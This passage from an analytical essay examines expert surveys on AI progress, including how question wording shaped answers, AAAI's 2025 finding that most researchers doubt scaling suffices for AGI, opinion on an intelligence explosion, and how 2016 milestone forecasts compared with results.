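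The wording of the questions may have influenced the answers. In 2016, the hardware question gave 75 and 20 as example answers, while the algorithm question gave only 20. People's estimates tend to move toward numbers they have just seen, so the examples may have raised the figure for hardware. In 2023, far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

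People also misjudge what would have happened otherwise. METR (2026) points out that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. They were judging their own recent work, whereas AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine how a decade could have gone differently for a whole field.

Even perfectly accurate answers would not distinguish the middle claim from the weak one. Cheaper hardware lets developers train larger systems and lets researchers test more ideas. A respondent who thought only the testing mattered could still have answered 60%.

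*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports another survey, of people who attended AI conferences in 2018. Of the respondents, 51.2% expected unlimited computing resources to at least double the rate of AI progress. Almost half expected a smaller effect or none, whereas the strong claim implies that unlimited compute would bring unlimited intelligence.

### Whether scaling current approaches is enough

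The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% were from companies. Few universities can afford the largest training runs, so most respondents probably had less direct experience of scaling than researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. They also had less money at stake in the answer.

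News reports changed the wording. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the respondents as doubting that "adding more computing power and data to current AI models" would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows the subject to language models in its headline, which is a different opinion. A researcher might think that predicting text will never be enough, but that a language model with reinforcement learning, tools and a good memory will be. She would agree with the headline, but her answer to AAAI would depend on whether she counted all those additions as current approaches.

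The result is a good reason to doubt that AI researchers generally expect scale to suffice, but it isn't evidence that they reject the middle claim. Someone among the 76% could believe that every tenfold increase in compute will make models more intelligent and still expect them to fall short of AGI, because the gains are too small, the money runs out or some necessary ability never appears.

The Decoder also lists weaknesses that the report's contributors saw in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory for past events. Continuous learning is still a problem for models in late 2026. Poor planning is a weaker objection than it was, since models can now complete much longer tasks.

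### Opinion on the intelligence explosion

The 2016 survey also included a question about an argument close to Good's. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers, and AI Impacts asked the same question in 2022.

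| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% |

In 2016, half of the 232 respondents thought the argument was more likely wrong than right, and 29% thought it was more likely right. By 2022, those shares had shifted to 46% and 33%, and fewer people were very confident either way. The median answer in 2023 was still "about even".

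These answers are only weak evidence of what respondents think about compute. The argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research, so a respondent could accept it without believing that faster hardware will ever produce such systems. It is also about the speed of technological progress rather than the intelligence of any machine, and it might hold even if the research were done by a huge number of AI systems no cleverer than people.

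A related question, closer to superintelligence, asked how soon machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" once they could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in 2016 gave this a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. But the question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI worker would meet the definition if the price of running it fell a thousandfold while its abilities stayed the same.

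### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a 2023 survey, which asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every job. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Before the second question, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

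Changing only the form of the question also makes a large difference. People asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Others, asked for the probability for fixed years, gave answers that put the same point 34 years away.

Forecasts also depend on when the survey was taken. The forecast date for machines that could do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, but Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in 2020. Most researchers seem to have changed their forecasts in response to products they could try rather than to the trend that had helped developers build them.

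### Forecasts and results

The 2016 survey asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. The results so far are mixed:

| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
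| Write a good high school history essay | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model had beaten the top human score on the 2024 contest |

Researchers were too optimistic about laundry, but they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, where computers can check many of the answers. Their forecast for the Putnam contest was about 25 years too late. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years. Within three years, Genewein and colleagues cited an AI-generated proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations.

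In the 2025 journal version of the paper on the later surveys, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 milestones across the rounds and find that forecasts for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. This is partly to be expected if some of the original dates had passed, or were about to pass, without the milestones being reached.

Experts have also misjudged which inputs would matter. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report polling experts in 2012 and 2013 on what would contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Nearly half chose cognitive science, and more than a third chose faster hardware. Nobody has built such machines yet, but the language models that have come closest depend far more on hardware and data than on cognitive science.

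But the researchers surveyed in 2018 overestimated how fast the supply of compute would grow. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing more than tenfold a year, and the median forecast gave this trend a better than 75% chance of continuing for ten years. Growth has since been closer to the 4.5-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Developers therefore reached the milestones in mathematics decades early with much less compute than these researchers had expected.

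The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP. To turn vague opinions into forecasts that can be checked, the organizers asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then based the next round's forecasting questions on the most common answers, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with at most a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7% through 2040.

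A forecast like this is easier to check than an opinion about whether scaling will lead to AGI, because anyone can see whether it was right when the date arrives. But hiring also depends on the economy and companies' plans, so a correct forecast wouldn't show that the experts understood how compute affects AI.

The missed forecasts in mathematics are a good reason to distrust experts who are confident that machines will need decades to master a skill whose results can be checked, but a weaker reason to dismiss the 76% in AAAI's survey. Much of the progress that surprised forecasters came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether adding these to a language model counts as scaling up a current approach or as a new one.
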